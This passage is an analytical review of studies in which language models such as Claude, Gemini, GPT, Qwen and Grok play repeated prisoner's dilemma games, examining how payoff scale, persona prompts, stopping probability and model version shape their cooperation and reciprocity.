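A player who calculates should respond when the relative payoffs change. Pal and colleagues tested this with a game in which mutual cooperation pays 10 points, mutual defection pays *x*, a player who exploits the other gets 10 + *x*, and the exploited player gets 0. Defecting earns a player *x* points more than cooperating, whatever the other does, so cooperation becomes harder to sustain as *x* rises.

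Claude played Forgiver at every value of *x* from 0 to 9. At *x* = 9, a constant defector would alternate between earning 19 and 9 points against it, averaging 14, compared with 10 for mutual cooperation. Claude therefore seems to have followed a fixed rule rather than calculated the payoffs. By contrast, the number of cases in which Gemini opened with cooperation fell from 50 at *x* = 0 to 5 at *x* = 9, and the number in which GPT-5 cooperated after exploiting an opponent fell from 50 to 11.

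Multiplying every payoff by the same number, by contrast, should not change how the models play, because the game is the same in different units. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Huynh, Duy-Minh and colleagues (2026) tested this on five newer models. Each model played ten-round games against a copy of itself. The payoffs were penalties to minimize, presented in a story about prison sentences: 2 each for mutual cooperation, 6 each for mutual defection, and, when one player exploited the other, 0 for the exploiter and 10 for the exploited player. The researchers multiplied these penalties by each of ten numbers from 0.01 to 1,000 and wrote the prompt in English, French, Arabic, Chinese and Vietnamese. Each player also received a one-sentence persona, either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". In all, the models played 10,000 games and made 200,000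 decisions.

| Model | Lowest cooperation rate at any scale | Highest | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1% | 45.2% | 8.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.9% | 49.4% | 9.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2% | 87.2% | 19.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 68.0% | 24.3 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 91.0% | 63.6 |

The highest and lowest rates would differ somewhat by chance alone, so Huynh and colleagues compared these differences with those they got by randomly shuffling the scale labels. Chance could not plausibly explain any of the observed differences. The biggest changes came at the smallest scales, where payoffs are fractions. The models' rates also moved in different directions, so the average over all five varied by only 15 points and hid most of the change in Grok's rate.

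Gemini cooperated more than Claude and GPT at every scale, the opposite of its reputation from 2025. But every player had a persona, and half of the players in each condition had instructions to be selfish, so these rates don't show how the models play by default.

The persona instructions sometimes backfired. When every payoff was 1 or less, Gemini cooperated 46 percentage points less with the cooperative persona than with the selfish one, but at larger payoff scales it cooperated 22 points more. Claude went from 22 points less to 21 points more. Qwen and Grok cooperated more with the selfish persona at every scale. Qwen cooperated 80% of the time on average with the selfish persona and 7% with the cooperative one. Huynh and colleagues suspect that the prison story confuses these models, since a prisoner can "cooperate" with a partner or with the interrogators. Pal and colleagues avoided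 this ambiguity by using L and R.

The effect of payoff size also varied by language. Within each model, it was about twice as large in the language where it was strongest as in the one where it was weakest, and for four of the five models it was strongest in English. The comparison between languages is flawed, however, because the Arabic and Chinese prompts listed penalties but told the model to maximise its reward. Huynh and colleagues kept this error from an earlier set of prompts so that their data would match the earlier data, and they don't attribute the differences to language alone. Comparisons of payoff sizes within one language are still sound, because the wording stayed the same.

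Most games also matched none of the four standard strategies that Huynh and colleagues looked for (always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift), although they didn't look for Forgiver or grim trigger. In all five models, a player's own last move had more influence on its next move than the opponent's last move did. Behaviour that looks "forgiving" or "ruthless" towards an opponent may therefore partly be a habit of repeating the player's own last move.

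### How much of a style belongs to the model

By a rough estimate from Pal and colleagues' counts, the wording of the prompt accounts for 86% of the variance in how often models cooperate, and the choice of model for 2%. The remaining 12% comes from models reacting differently to the same sentence. The estimate uses each model's share of cooperative answers over all five situations, with and without each added sentence. Averaged over the ten wordings, the models range only from 46% (GPT-4o) to 61% (GPT-5). Averaged over the models, the wordings range from 1% ("Exploit the other agent as much as possible") to 96% ("Be a saint").

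These percentages depend on which prompts the researchers chose, and most of the nine sentences were meant to push the models towards one extreme or the other. Huynh and colleagues averaged over the personas, varied only language and payoff size, and found that the model and its reactions to each language explained most of the variance. The models also differed widely at Pal and colleagues' baseline, where Claude cooperated in 80% of its answers and GPT-4o in 40%.

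The models have different strategies under one fixed, neutral prompt, and the differences are too large to be chance. But descriptions of those strategies don't reliably carry over to other prompts. Gemini can be one of the harshest players at baseline and the most forgiving when the prompt includes a sentence about fairness. A label like "ruthless" therefore describes how a model plays under a particular prompt, and even small changes to that prompt may make the label wrong.

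Some differences between models appear only when the prompt changes. When told to maximise their own points or think about winning, GPT-5 and Llama still opened with cooperation, while Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o stopped doing so. A model's sensitivity to such wording may be more informative than its strategy under any single prompt. The 2025 tournaments could not measure this because every model received the same instructions throughout.

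## What happens when matches are likely to end sooner

The stopping probabilities at which a player should switch to defection can be calculated from the payoffs in the 2025 tournaments and used as a standard for judging the models.

### Where cooperation stops paying

Suppose the opponent plays grim trigger and each round has probability *p* of being the last. A match then lasts 1/*p* rounds on average, so a player who always cooperates earns an average of 3/*p* points. A player who always defects earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, averaging 4 + 1/*p*. The two totals are equal at *p* = 1/2, so always cooperating does at least as well as always defecting when the continuation probability, 1 − *p*, is at least 1/2.

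Tit-for-tat is easier to exploit because it returns to cooperation as soon as the player does. Against it, a player can also defect and cooperate by turns, earning 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. The third round takes place with probability (1 − *p*)², the fifth with probability (1 − *p*)⁴, and so on, so this plan earns 5/(1 − (1 − *p*)²), which simplifies to 5/(*p*(2 − *p*)). It equals 3/*p* when *p* = 1/3. Cooperating with tit-for-tat therefore needs a continuation probability of at least 2/3. These are the average points per match against tit-for-tat, ignoring the 30-round cap:

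| Stopping probability | Always cooperate | Defect and cooperate by turns | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 26.3 | 14 |
| 25% | 12 | 11.4 | 8 |
| 75% | 4 | 5.33 | 5.33 |

No more elaborate plan can beat the best of these three, because tit-for-tat's next move depends only on the player's last one.

When a match has a 75% chance of ending after each round, defection is the right opening against any opponent that opens with cooperation, whatever it does later. Defecting gains 2 points at once. On average, only a third of a round follows, so even if the opponent's reaction lowers the player's score from 5 points per round to 1, the worst possible case, the expected loss is 1.33 points, less than the initial gain.

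A player usually doesn't know its opponent's strategy, but that uncertainty hardly weakens the case for cooperation when a match has a 25% chance of ending after each round. If every opponent either plays grim trigger or always defects, grim trigger earns an average of 12 points against the former and 3 against the latter, while always defecting earns 8 and 4. Grim trigger is therefore the better choice if more than one in five opponents play it too, or more than one in 17 when the chance of ending is 10%.

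To score well, a player should switch to defection once the chance of the match ending after each round passes some point between 25% and 75%. At 25%, it should still cooperate with opponents that return cooperation and defect against those that don't.

### How people respond

Economists have run this experiment with people many times. In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) pooled data from 15 studies, covering 157,170 choices by 2,415 participants. In the earliest experiments, from 1978 and 1983, cooperation responded only weakly to the stopping probability. In the 1978 experiment, first-round cooperation rose from 19% to 36% when the stopping probability fell from 89.5% to 10.5%. Participants in those early experiments played a single match under each condition, against a computer program. Later experimenters let people play many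 matches and found a much stronger response. In one of these later studies, cooperation was four times as common at a stopping probability of 25% as in single-round games.

Dal Bó and Fréchette fitted equations that predict first-round cooperation from the payoffs, the continuation probability and the number of matches a person has played. For the payoffs of the 2025 tournaments, the equations give these rates:

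| Participant's match | 10% | 25% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 58% | 56% | 47% |
| Seventh | 63% | 56% | 31% |
| Fifteenth | 75% | 64% | 23% |

The 75% column is the least certain because none of the pooled experiments used a stopping probability between 50% and 100%, so the equations have to interpolate. The 25% column has better support because 114 people in one of the studies played at that stopping probability with equivalent payoffs.

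Even experienced people don't follow the theory closely. By these figures, about a third would defect in the first round when the chance of the match ending after each round is 25%, and nearly a quarter would cooperate when it is 75%. *Facing the Grim Truth*, an experimental study of people playing against computer opponents, describes both departures as common, with some people cooperating in a single-round game and many always defecting even when grim trigger could sustain cooperation.

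The language models in the 2025 tournaments carried nothing over from one match to the next, so in one respect every match was their first. But they had also been trained on a lot of writing about the game, which first-time participants usually haven't read, so it isn't obvious which row of the table they should resemble.

### From 10% to 25%

These are the models' overall cooperation rates in the six tournaments between Google's and OpenAI's models, leaving out the one with mutation:

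| Model | 10% | 25% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 63.1% | 47.3% | not tested |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 80.9% | 80.2% | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.2% | 76.8% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.6% | 87.1% | 95.7% |

Claude 3 Haiku is missing because it played only at 10%.

When the chance of a match ending after each round rose from 10% to 25%, both Gemini models cooperated less, while cooperation by both OpenAI models did not change. Payne and Alloui-Cros count this in Gemini's favour. They write that OpenAI's models should rationally defect more as future rounds become less likely.

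Against tit-for-tat, cooperation still earns clearly more than defection when the chance of a match ending after each round rises from 10% to 25%. Defection does become relatively more attractive, earning two thirds as much as cooperation at 25%, compared with less than half as much at 10%. A model therefore makes no mistake by treating reciprocators the same way at both rates, and it gives up points if it starts defecting against them at 25%.

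Payne and Alloui-Cros also judge similar decisions differently. In one match with a 25% chance of ending after each round, Gemini and its opponent had cooperated for six rounds. Gemini noted that the match would last four more rounds on average and cooperated again, which Payne and Alloui-Cros call careful, detailed reasoning. In another match, OpenAI's model and its opponent had cooperated for two rounds. The model mentioned the 25% chance of the match ending and cooperated again, but Payne and Alloui-Cros call its logic "sketchy, almost illogical". Gemini gave the better argument, but both models made the same reasonable move. Constant defection would have earned Gemini slightly more (13.1 points on average, compared with 12 for cooperation) because its opponent was playing win-stay lose-shift, but Gemini could not have known that.

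Gemini's newer model did outscore OpenAI's by 2.3% per move at a 25% stopping probability, after finishing just behind at 10%. But the four classic strategies that defect unprovoked made up a third of the population throughout the tournament at 25%, and about a fifth at 10%. Refusing to forgive such players often raises a player's score at any stopping probability. This difference in opponents could also explain part of the fall in Gemini's cooperation rate.

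Fingerprints should be less sensitive to the mix of opponents. Those of the newer models changed as follows:

| Model and stopping probability | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 10% | 0.992 | 0.034 | 0.202 | 0.083 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 25% | 0.981 | 0.017 | 0.128 | 0.122 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 75% | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| GPT-4o-mini, 10% | 0.992 | 0.155 | 0.333 | 0.089 |
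| GPT-4o-mini, 25% | 0.995 | 0.185 | 0.559 | 0.160 |
| GPT-4o-mini, 75% | 1.000 | 0.167 | none | none |

Gemini's strategy showed little sign of changing as the chance of a match ending after each round rose from 10% to 25%. Payne and Alloui-Cros write that Gemini became progressively more ruthless, and cite its forgiveness rate, which fell from 3.4% to 1.7%. This is how often it cooperated after being exploited. But Gemini's score and cooperation rate at 25% imply that it made at most about 60 decisions after being exploited, so 1.7% can only be a single cooperative move, compared with two or three at 10%. Its rate of cooperation after mutual defection rose from 8.3% to 12.2%.

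The largest change belongs to OpenAI's model, which returned to cooperation after exploiting an opponent 33% of the time at 10% and 56% of the time at 25%. Payne and Alloui-Cros find this puzzling, because a good reputation is worth less in a shorter match. It is still worth a lot at 25%, however. A player that has just exploited tit-for-tat can expect to be exploited in the next round if it returns to cooperation, and will then earn 3 points in every round after that, for an average of 9 points over the rest of the match. If it keeps defecting, it will average only 4. (Against grim trigger, which never forgives, continued defection is better by 4 points to 3.)

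The increase may also be smaller than it looks. By a rough estimate, the model made only about 35 decisions after DC when the stopping probability was 25%, so the 95% confidence interval around its 56% rate runs from about 40% to 70%. In the mutation tournament, where the stopping probability was 10%, its rate was 45%, halfway between the two figures. Because the rate varied that much between two tournaments with the same stopping probability, it is hard to attribute the rest of the increase to shorter matches.

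### The few later rounds at 75%

When matches had a 75% chance of ending after each round, Gemini nearly stopped cooperating, as the theory recommends, while OpenAI's model cooperated in 95.7% of its moves and died out. Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that OpenAI's strategy collapsed into "pure, unconditional cooperation". They also report that in 194 decisions the model never defected first, but retaliated five times after an opponent exploited it.

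These numbers are inconsistent. Five defections in 194 decisions would give a cooperation rate of 97.4%, and no whole number of defections out of 194 would give 95.7%. The total of 194 is also too high. The model's two copies each played 23 matches in each of two phases, and matches averaged 1.33 rounds, so the expected total is about 123 decisions, and reaching 194 by chance is almost impossible.

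The figures are consistent if the model made 116 decisions instead. Five defections in 116 decisions give a cooperation rate of 95.7%, and the forgiveness rate of 0.167, or one in six, matches five retaliations and one case of forgiveness. So the statement that the model never defected first is probably right, and the figure of 194 is probably wrong.

Of those 116 decisions, 92 were opening moves, because two copies each played 23 matches per phase over two phases. The fingerprint at 75% is therefore based on only the 24 decisions in later rounds, 18 after mutual cooperation and six after an exploitation.

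The model retaliated in five cases out of six, about as often as in the longer matches, so the results don't show a collapse into unconditional cooperation. Its overall cooperation rate rose only because opening moves, on which it always cooperated, made up four fifths of its decisions. If it had always opened with cooperation and otherwise followed its fingerprint from the tournament at 25%, it would have been expected to cooperate in 111 of the same 116 situations, which is how often it did. So there is no evidence in the record that shorter matches changed the model's strategy in either direction. Its mistake was to keep opening with cooperation where that was no longer advantageous.

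Gemini made about 1,450 decisions at 75%, a much longer record, but most of these were also opening moves. It cooperated about 32 times, and all of these must have been opening moves because it never cooperated after any of the four outcomes. It therefore opened with defection in 97% of its 1,081 matches. Only about a quarter of the 32 matches it opened with cooperation would have reached a second round, so its fingerprint entries after CC and CD are based on roughly eight decisions in total. The evidence that Gemini changed its opening move is very strong, but there is almost no evidence of how it would have treated an established partner in matches this short.

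That change was also far larger than any seen in people. According to the fitted equations, experienced people would cooperate in the first round 75% of the time when the stopping probability is 10%, and 23% of the time when it is 75%. OpenAI's model responded to the stopping probability even less than people playing their first match did.

### Stated chances from 1% to 50%

The 2025 tournaments used only three stopping probabilities, and the populations changed along with them. Pal and colleagues avoided the changing populations by asking for single decisions. They added the sentence "After each round the interaction ends with probability" followed by 0.01, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5 to their neutral prompt, and again asked every question 50 times.

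Claude Sonnet 4 gave the same answers at all four values, playing Forgiver throughout. Llama 3.3 played grim trigger throughout, apart from two stray answers. No model ever cooperated right after an opponent had exploited it. The answers that did change noticeably are these, as the number of times out of 50 that the model cooperated:

| Model and situation | 1% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
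| Gemini 2.5 Pro, opening | 49 | 45 | 30 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, after CC | 50 | 50 | 49 | 44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, after DD | 24 | 32 | 10 | 6 |
| GPT-5, after DC | 43 | 42 | 39 | 9 |
| GPT-5, after DD | 50 | 49 | 50 | 32 |
| GPT-4o, after DD | 17 | 17 | 30 | 13 |

The supplement contains a second table for this experiment, with different numbers for Gemini and GPT-4o. In that table, Gemini's cooperative openings fall from 49 to 37, 25 and 23 as the stopping probability rises, and GPT-4o's figures after mutual defection are 41, 13, 27 and 28. Gemini opens with cooperation less often and GPT-4o changes irregularly in both tables, but how much Gemini responds is uncertain.

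Pal and colleagues expected cooperation to decline steadily as matches became likely to end sooner, so they count Gemini and GPT-5 as the most sensible. The thresholds only partly support this judgement. At a 20% stopping probability, cooperating with grim trigger earns 15 points on average and defecting earns 9, so Gemini had little reason to open with cooperation less often, but it was already doing so. Its gradual decline looks more like human behaviour than like the theory. The equations of Dal Bó and Fréchette predict that experienced people would open with cooperation 81%, 75%, 68% and 43% of the time at the same four stopping probabilities.

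GPT-5's play hardly changed between 1% and 20% but changed a great deal between 20% and 50%, where both thresholds lie. Even at 50%, it opened with cooperation 49 times out of 50. What changed was that it became less likely to make peace after a conflict.

Claude and Llama both ignored the stopping probability, but only Claude's strategy suffers from this. Two grim trigger players have no reason to defect at any stopping probability up to 50%, so Llama had nothing to correct. Against Forgiver, however, constant defection pays slightly better than cooperation even in long matches, and its advantage grows as they get shorter:

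| Stopping probability | Cooperating with Forgiver | Always defecting against it | Advantage of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 301 | 0.3% |
| 10% | 30 | 31.1 | 4% |
| 20% | 15 | 16.1 | 7% |
| 50% | 6 | 7.3 | 22% |

Mentioning that a match might end also caused some changes regardless of how likely that was. Llama sometimes cooperated after being exploited at baseline, but never did with a 1% chance of ending, even though such matches last 100 rounds on average, long enough for forgiveness to be worthwhile. GPT-4o changed in the opposite direction, from never cooperating after mutual defection to sometimes doing so.

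An older model reacted much more strongly to the mention of a possible ending. Pal and colleagues cite an experiment by Akata and colleagues in which GPT-4 defected in every round once the prompt included even a very small chance of ending. Pal and colleagues did not find this reaction in GPT-4o. A model that reacted this way would look insensitive to the stopping probability, since it would defect at 1% just as it does at 50%. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), which reports an experiment where people played the repeated game with an AI partner, describes GPT-4 in its literature review as unresponsive to changes in the continuation probability. The review also covers an experiment in which language models cooperated at high rates almost regardless of that probability. Gemini 2.5 Flash's reversal at 75% is therefore unusual among language models as well as among people.

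### A single round, and exactly ten

Pal and colleagues' range stops at 50%, the threshold for grim trigger, where the theory begins to rule out mutual cooperation. They also tested the extreme case, a game of one round, and told the models in the prompt that there would be no further interaction. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated in 50 attempts each, Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated 8 times, and Llama cooperated all 50 times.

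Claude therefore does distinguish a repeated game from a single round. It always opened with cooperation when the chance of ending was 50% and always defected when it was 100%, so it must switch somewhere in between, as must GPT-4o and GPT-5. In the 2025 tournament with a 75% chance of ending, Claude would have played like Gemini if it switches at 60%, and like OpenAI's model if it switches at 90%. Llama cooperated even in a single round, which is a mistake for a player that wants points and the clearest case of a model failing to respond to how long the game would last.

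Other models do this too. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) tested mostly open models over 100 rounds in which the prompt announced that the opponent would change. A new opponent can't reward or punish a model for how it treated an earlier one, so each round resembles a separate game. Several of the models cooperated more than 80% of the time, while people in a comparable experiment cooperated 28.5% of the time.

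A fixed, known length instead tests whether a player notices that no rounds follow the last one. Pal and colleagues had every pair of models, including each model and a copy of itself, play one game of exactly ten rounds and one of at least ten. All five models cooperated throughout the open-ended games. In the games of exactly ten rounds, the only defections were GPT-5's, in the last round of each game it played.

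Defecting in the last round scores more whatever the opponent does, so the other four gave up 2 points against every cooperative opponent. Claude and GPT-4o had always defected in the one-round game, which offers the same choice. But the last round of the ten-round game followed nine rounds of mutual cooperation, and the prompt gave the game's length and the current round number but did not state that this round was the last. Either difference could explain why they cooperated.

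GPT-5 did not extend this reasoning to the ninth round and earlier, as the standard argument for a known ending requires. Against these opponents, defecting in the ninth round would probably have provoked a defection in the tenth, for a total of 6 points over the two rounds, whereas waiting until the tenth scored 8. Defecting one round earlier would have scored more only against its own copy, which also defected in the tenth round.

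### Two meanings of a persistent style

Payne and Alloui-Cros call the models' fingerprints persistent, yet they also praise Gemini for changing its play as matches became shorter. These claims conflict if a persistent fingerprint has to be the same at every stopping probability, but not if a model only has to respond to the stopping probability in the same way each time it is tested. For example, a player could always follow the same rule, using grim trigger at stopping probabilities up to 50% and always defecting above that, and its fingerprint would still differ between the two ranges.

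Gemini 2.5 Flash has no constant fingerprint, since it went from almost always continuing mutual cooperation to never doing so. Some evidence suggests that Gemini models respond similarly to a higher stopping probability. As it rose, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated less in tournaments, and Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated less in separate questions with different wording. The size of the drop varied, however, and the tournament figures for stopping probabilities up to 25% could partly reflect the opponents.

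OpenAI's models came closer to having a constant fingerprint. GPT-4o-mini's few later decisions at 75% matched what its fingerprint at 25% would predict, and GPT-4o and GPT-5 kept opening with cooperation up to 50%. But GPT-5 became much harsher after a conflict at 50%, so the horizon did affect how at least one of OpenAI's models played.

Claude Sonnet 4 had the same fingerprint at stopping probabilities from 1% to 50%, the most constant of any model from the three companies. It is unclear whether this is typical of Claude models, because Claude 3 Haiku has results at only one stopping probability.

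Comparing responses properly would require testing many more stopping probabilities between 25% and 100%, because the thresholds lie in that range and almost all the existing tests leave a gap there. Opening moves would be enough to start with, since every match has one and they don't depend on the opponent. Researchers could then compare the stopping probability at which cooperation ends across prompts and models.

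## Whether a style lasts across model versions

Payne and Alloui-Cros named the styles after companies, but they based each label on only one or two small models. Researchers need to run the same test on several versions from each company to learn whether a style is shared across a company's models or specific to one of them.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, in 51,906 trials. Each prisoner's dilemma lasted ten rounds, and the prompt included the current round number, the total number of rounds and all previous moves. The two options were labelled with arbitrary letters, such as J and F, which changed from trial to trial.

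The study's main measure is a cooperation rate averaged over ten games, although it appears in one figure as a prisoner's dilemma rate. Four of the games are versions of the prisoner's dilemma with different payoffs, and the others are mostly group games, such as deciding how much to put into a shared pot. In one of the four versions, exploiting the other player earns 7 points instead of 5. Two players who took turns exploiting each other in that version would average 3.5 points a round, compared with 3 for constant cooperation, so a low cooperation rate isn't always a sign of hostility.

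Sixteen models, most of them cheap, played each other, copies of themselves and fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, with five trials of each combination. Nine larger models played only the fixed strategies, with one trial of each. Comparisons within either group are therefore more reliable than comparisons between the two.

### Cooperation from one version to the next

| Product line | Cooperation rates, oldest version first |
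|---|---|
| OpenAI, mini | GPT-4o Mini 50.3%, GPT-4.1 Mini 38.5%, GPT-5 Mini 6.3% |
| OpenAI, nano | GPT-4.1 Nano 15.1%, GPT-5 Nano 1.5% |
| OpenAI, full size | GPT-4.1 53.7%, GPT-5.3 23.0%, GPT-5.4 48.4% |
| Google, Flash | Gemini 2.0 8.3%, Gemini 2.5 28.5%, Gemini 3 56.8% |
| Google, Pro | Gemini 3 56.2%, Gemini 3.1 35.7% |
| Anthropic, Haiku | Claude Haiku 4.5 39.8% (39.3% in its "thinking" mode) |
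| Anthropic, Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.5 69.0%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 70.9% |
| Anthropic, Opus | Claude Opus 4.5 70.4%, Claude Opus 4.6 71.5% |

Affonso emphasises that OpenAI's cooperation rate fell from 50.3% to 1.5% while Google's rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. OpenAI's fall is partly due to model size, because the comparison starts with GPT-4o Mini and ends with the smaller GPT-5 Nano, and GPT-4.1 Nano already cooperated much less than GPT-4.1 Mini. But cooperation still fell from 50.3% to 6.3% between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini, so the defection rate rose from 49.7% to 93.7%, slightly less than double. Affonso warns that a company making this upgrade would get a model that defects 33 times more often, but that figure is the ratio between the cooperation rates of GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano.

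The larger models don't follow these trends. GPT-5.4's cooperation rate was 25 percentage points higher than GPT-5.3's, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 20 points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's. The number of trials varies from 56 to 90 per model, so some models must have missed combinations of game and opponent that others played. This can't explain the gap between the two OpenAI models. GPT-5.4 had 80 trials and GPT-5.3 had 90, and even if GPT-5.4 had defected throughout ten more, its cooperation rate would still have been 43%.

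Claude's rates look stable, but they cover only two successive releases, 4.5 and 4.6. Affonso's chart of changes between generations includes a 30-point rise for Anthropic, but this is the difference between the cheap Haiku models and the larger ones, not between older and newer models.

Part of that difference may also come from the opponents. Haiku 4.5's opponents cooperated in half of the rounds it responded to, and Opus 4.6's in 72%. After the first round, Haiku cooperated in 37% of rounds and Opus in 68%. If Haiku had met as much cooperation as Opus but kept its own way of reacting to each move, it would have cooperated in about 51%. Different opponents could account for nearly half of the gap, though this may overstate their effect, since opponents also cooperate more with a more cooperative model.

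### What a known ending changes

The 2025 matches ended at random, while Affonso's models knew that the tenth round was the last. In theory, knowing this should lead both players to defect throughout. GPT-5 Nano nearly did so, cooperating less than 3% of the time in every round. It might still cooperate if it didn't know when the match would end.

Its approach gave up points against opponents that return cooperation. Defecting in all ten rounds against tit-for-tat earns 14 points, while cooperating for nine and defecting in the tenth earns 32. The full-size GPT-5 played the second way in Pal and colleagues' ten-round games. The prompts differed, but the contrast is another reason not to attribute one style to a whole generation of models.

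Affonso planned to test other wordings but didn't on a large scale. One added sentence can turn a cooperative model into a constant defector, so some shifts between versions may be changes in how models react to this particular prompt.

### The last round

These are the cooperation rates at the start and end of the ten-round games:

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
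| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 64.8% | 56.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | 30.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |

Claude Opus 4.6 played the last round much like the one before. Its cooperation rate had already fallen to 56% by then, probably because many of the fixed opponents defect and Claude defects in reply. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of the games until round 9 and then defected in all of them. By comparison, Affonso puts human cooperation in the last round of such games at 10% to 20%.

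Affonso suggests that cooperation may be a "terminal value" for the Claude models, something they pursue for its own sake, but accepts that they may just not reason backward from the end of the game. Pal and colleagues' results support the second explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 always defected in their one-round game, where a model that valued cooperation for its own sake should have cooperated. But Sonnet 4 is an earlier version and was given a different prompt, so this result doesn't settle the question for Opus 4.6.

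Sonnet 4.6 cooperated almost twice as often in the last round as the other Sonnet model. Tracking only average cooperation would have missed this change, because the two models differ by only 2 points overall. With about 90 games each, the last-round difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Gemini's last-round defection is consistent with 2025 results in which Gemini 2.5 Flash almost stopped cooperating when matches were likely to end after one round. GPT-4.1 did nearly the same, so the behaviour isn't unique to Gemini. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, cooperated in the tenth round of Pal and colleagues' games, so either Google's newer models have changed or the wording made the difference.

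### Grudges and reciprocity

Affonso also calculated how often each model cooperated after its opponent had cooperated and after its opponent had defected, then sorted the models into types.

| Model | After cooperation | After defection | Affonso's type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | Strict reciprocator |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 5.1% | Strict reciprocator |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.0% | 11.1% | Moderate reciprocator |
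| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | Grudge-holder |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | Grudge-holder |
| GPT-4o Mini | 67.2% | 18.3% | Moderate reciprocator |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% | Strict reciprocator |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.8% | 4.8% | Strict reciprocator |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | Unconditional defector |

Unlike the 2025 fingerprints, these rates don't account for the model's own previous move. The "after defection" column therefore combines forgiving exploitation (after CD) with trying to end mutual defection (after DD).

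The difference between a strict reciprocator and a grudge-holder can be small. Both types cooperate more than 60% of the time after cooperation, but grudge-holders cooperate less than 3% of the time after a defection. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated after 8 of 179 defections (4.5%) and Gemini 3 Pro after 5 of 181 (2.8%), so a difference of three moves puts them in different categories. GPT-4.1 meets the definition of a grudge-holder, but Affonso lists it as a strict reciprocator.

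The definition would also count tit-for-tat as a grudge-holder, because tit-for-tat never cooperates right after an opponent's defection. But tit-for-tat forgives as soon as the opponent cooperates again, while a player that holds a grudge keeps defecting. The Gemini 3 models cooperated less than Claude Opus 4.6 after an opponent's cooperation, but their last-round defections lower that rate. Without the last round, Gemini 3 Pro's rate would be about 87%, close to Claude Sonnet 4.5's 88.7% with the last round included.

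Unusually, Meta's Llama 3.3 cooperated more often after defections (22.2%) than after cooperative moves (14.3%). In Pal and colleagues' experiment, the same model had always continued mutual cooperation, so this pattern may also depend on the prompt or the game.

### Which of the 2025 labels survive

GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash played in both the 2025 tournaments and Affonso's study, and both cooperated far less in Affonso's. In the 2025 tournament against classic strategies with a 10% stopping probability, GPT-4o Mini cooperated 87.6% of the time and Gemini 85.2%. In Affonso's games, their rates were 50.3% and 28.5%. The models were nominally the same, so the rules, wording and opponents must account for most of the drop. Comparing an old model's rate from 2025 with a new model's rate from 2026 therefore doesn't show whether the new version caused the difference.

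GPT-4o Mini was again more cooperative than Gemini 2.5 Flash and more willing to cooperate after a defection. The labels "cooperative" and "ruthless" describe a real difference between these two models, which appears under two quite different sets of rules.

GPT-4o Mini is in both studies, so it can also serve as a baseline for newer models. In the all-model contest of 2025, Claude 3 Haiku cooperated more often than GPT-4o Mini after every kind of defection. In Affonso's study, all six Claude models cooperated less often than GPT-4o Mini after an opponent defected, at most 8.8% of the time compared with 18.3%. Haiku 4.5, the closest successor to Claude 3 Haiku, cooperated 5.1% of the time against the same set of opponents as GPT-4o Mini. The label "forgiving" therefore doesn't fit the newer Claude models. The Sonnet and Opus models are the most cooperative in the study because they open with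 cooperation and return it, but they punish defection about as reliably as tit-for-tat.

The label "cooperative" no longer fits OpenAI's models as a group. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 cooperated about as much as GPT-4o Mini. GPT-5.3 cooperated less than half as much, and the small GPT-5 models hardly cooperated at all.

The label "ruthless" only partly fits Google's newer models. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated much less than GPT-4o Mini overall, whereas Gemini 3 Flash cooperated more. But Gemini 3 Flash was less forgiving than its predecessor and almost never cooperated after a defection.

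### Does the developer predict the style?

Affonso claims that a model's developer explains more of the variation in cooperation than its size, reasoning ability or generation. The table cited as evidence lists averages and ranges for each developer but doesn't compare the developer's effect with those of the other factors. Some of its averages also don't match the study's data. For example, it gives Anthropic's mean as 55.2%, but the six published rates average 60.2%.

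In a rough check using the published rates for the 20 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the developer accounts for about 36% of the variance in cooperation rates. Dividing the models into the nine larger ones and the eleven cheaper ones accounts for about 38%. The second figure also includes the effect of the two groups' different opponents, so it doesn't prove that size matters more. But there is no sign that the developer is the dominant factor.

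Knowing the developer helps predict the rates of the larger models, where Claude's lie between 69% and 72% and all the others between 23% and 56%. It barely helps with the cheaper models, where Google's rates range from 8% to 57% and OpenAI's from 2% to 50%, and Haiku's falls in the middle of both ranges.

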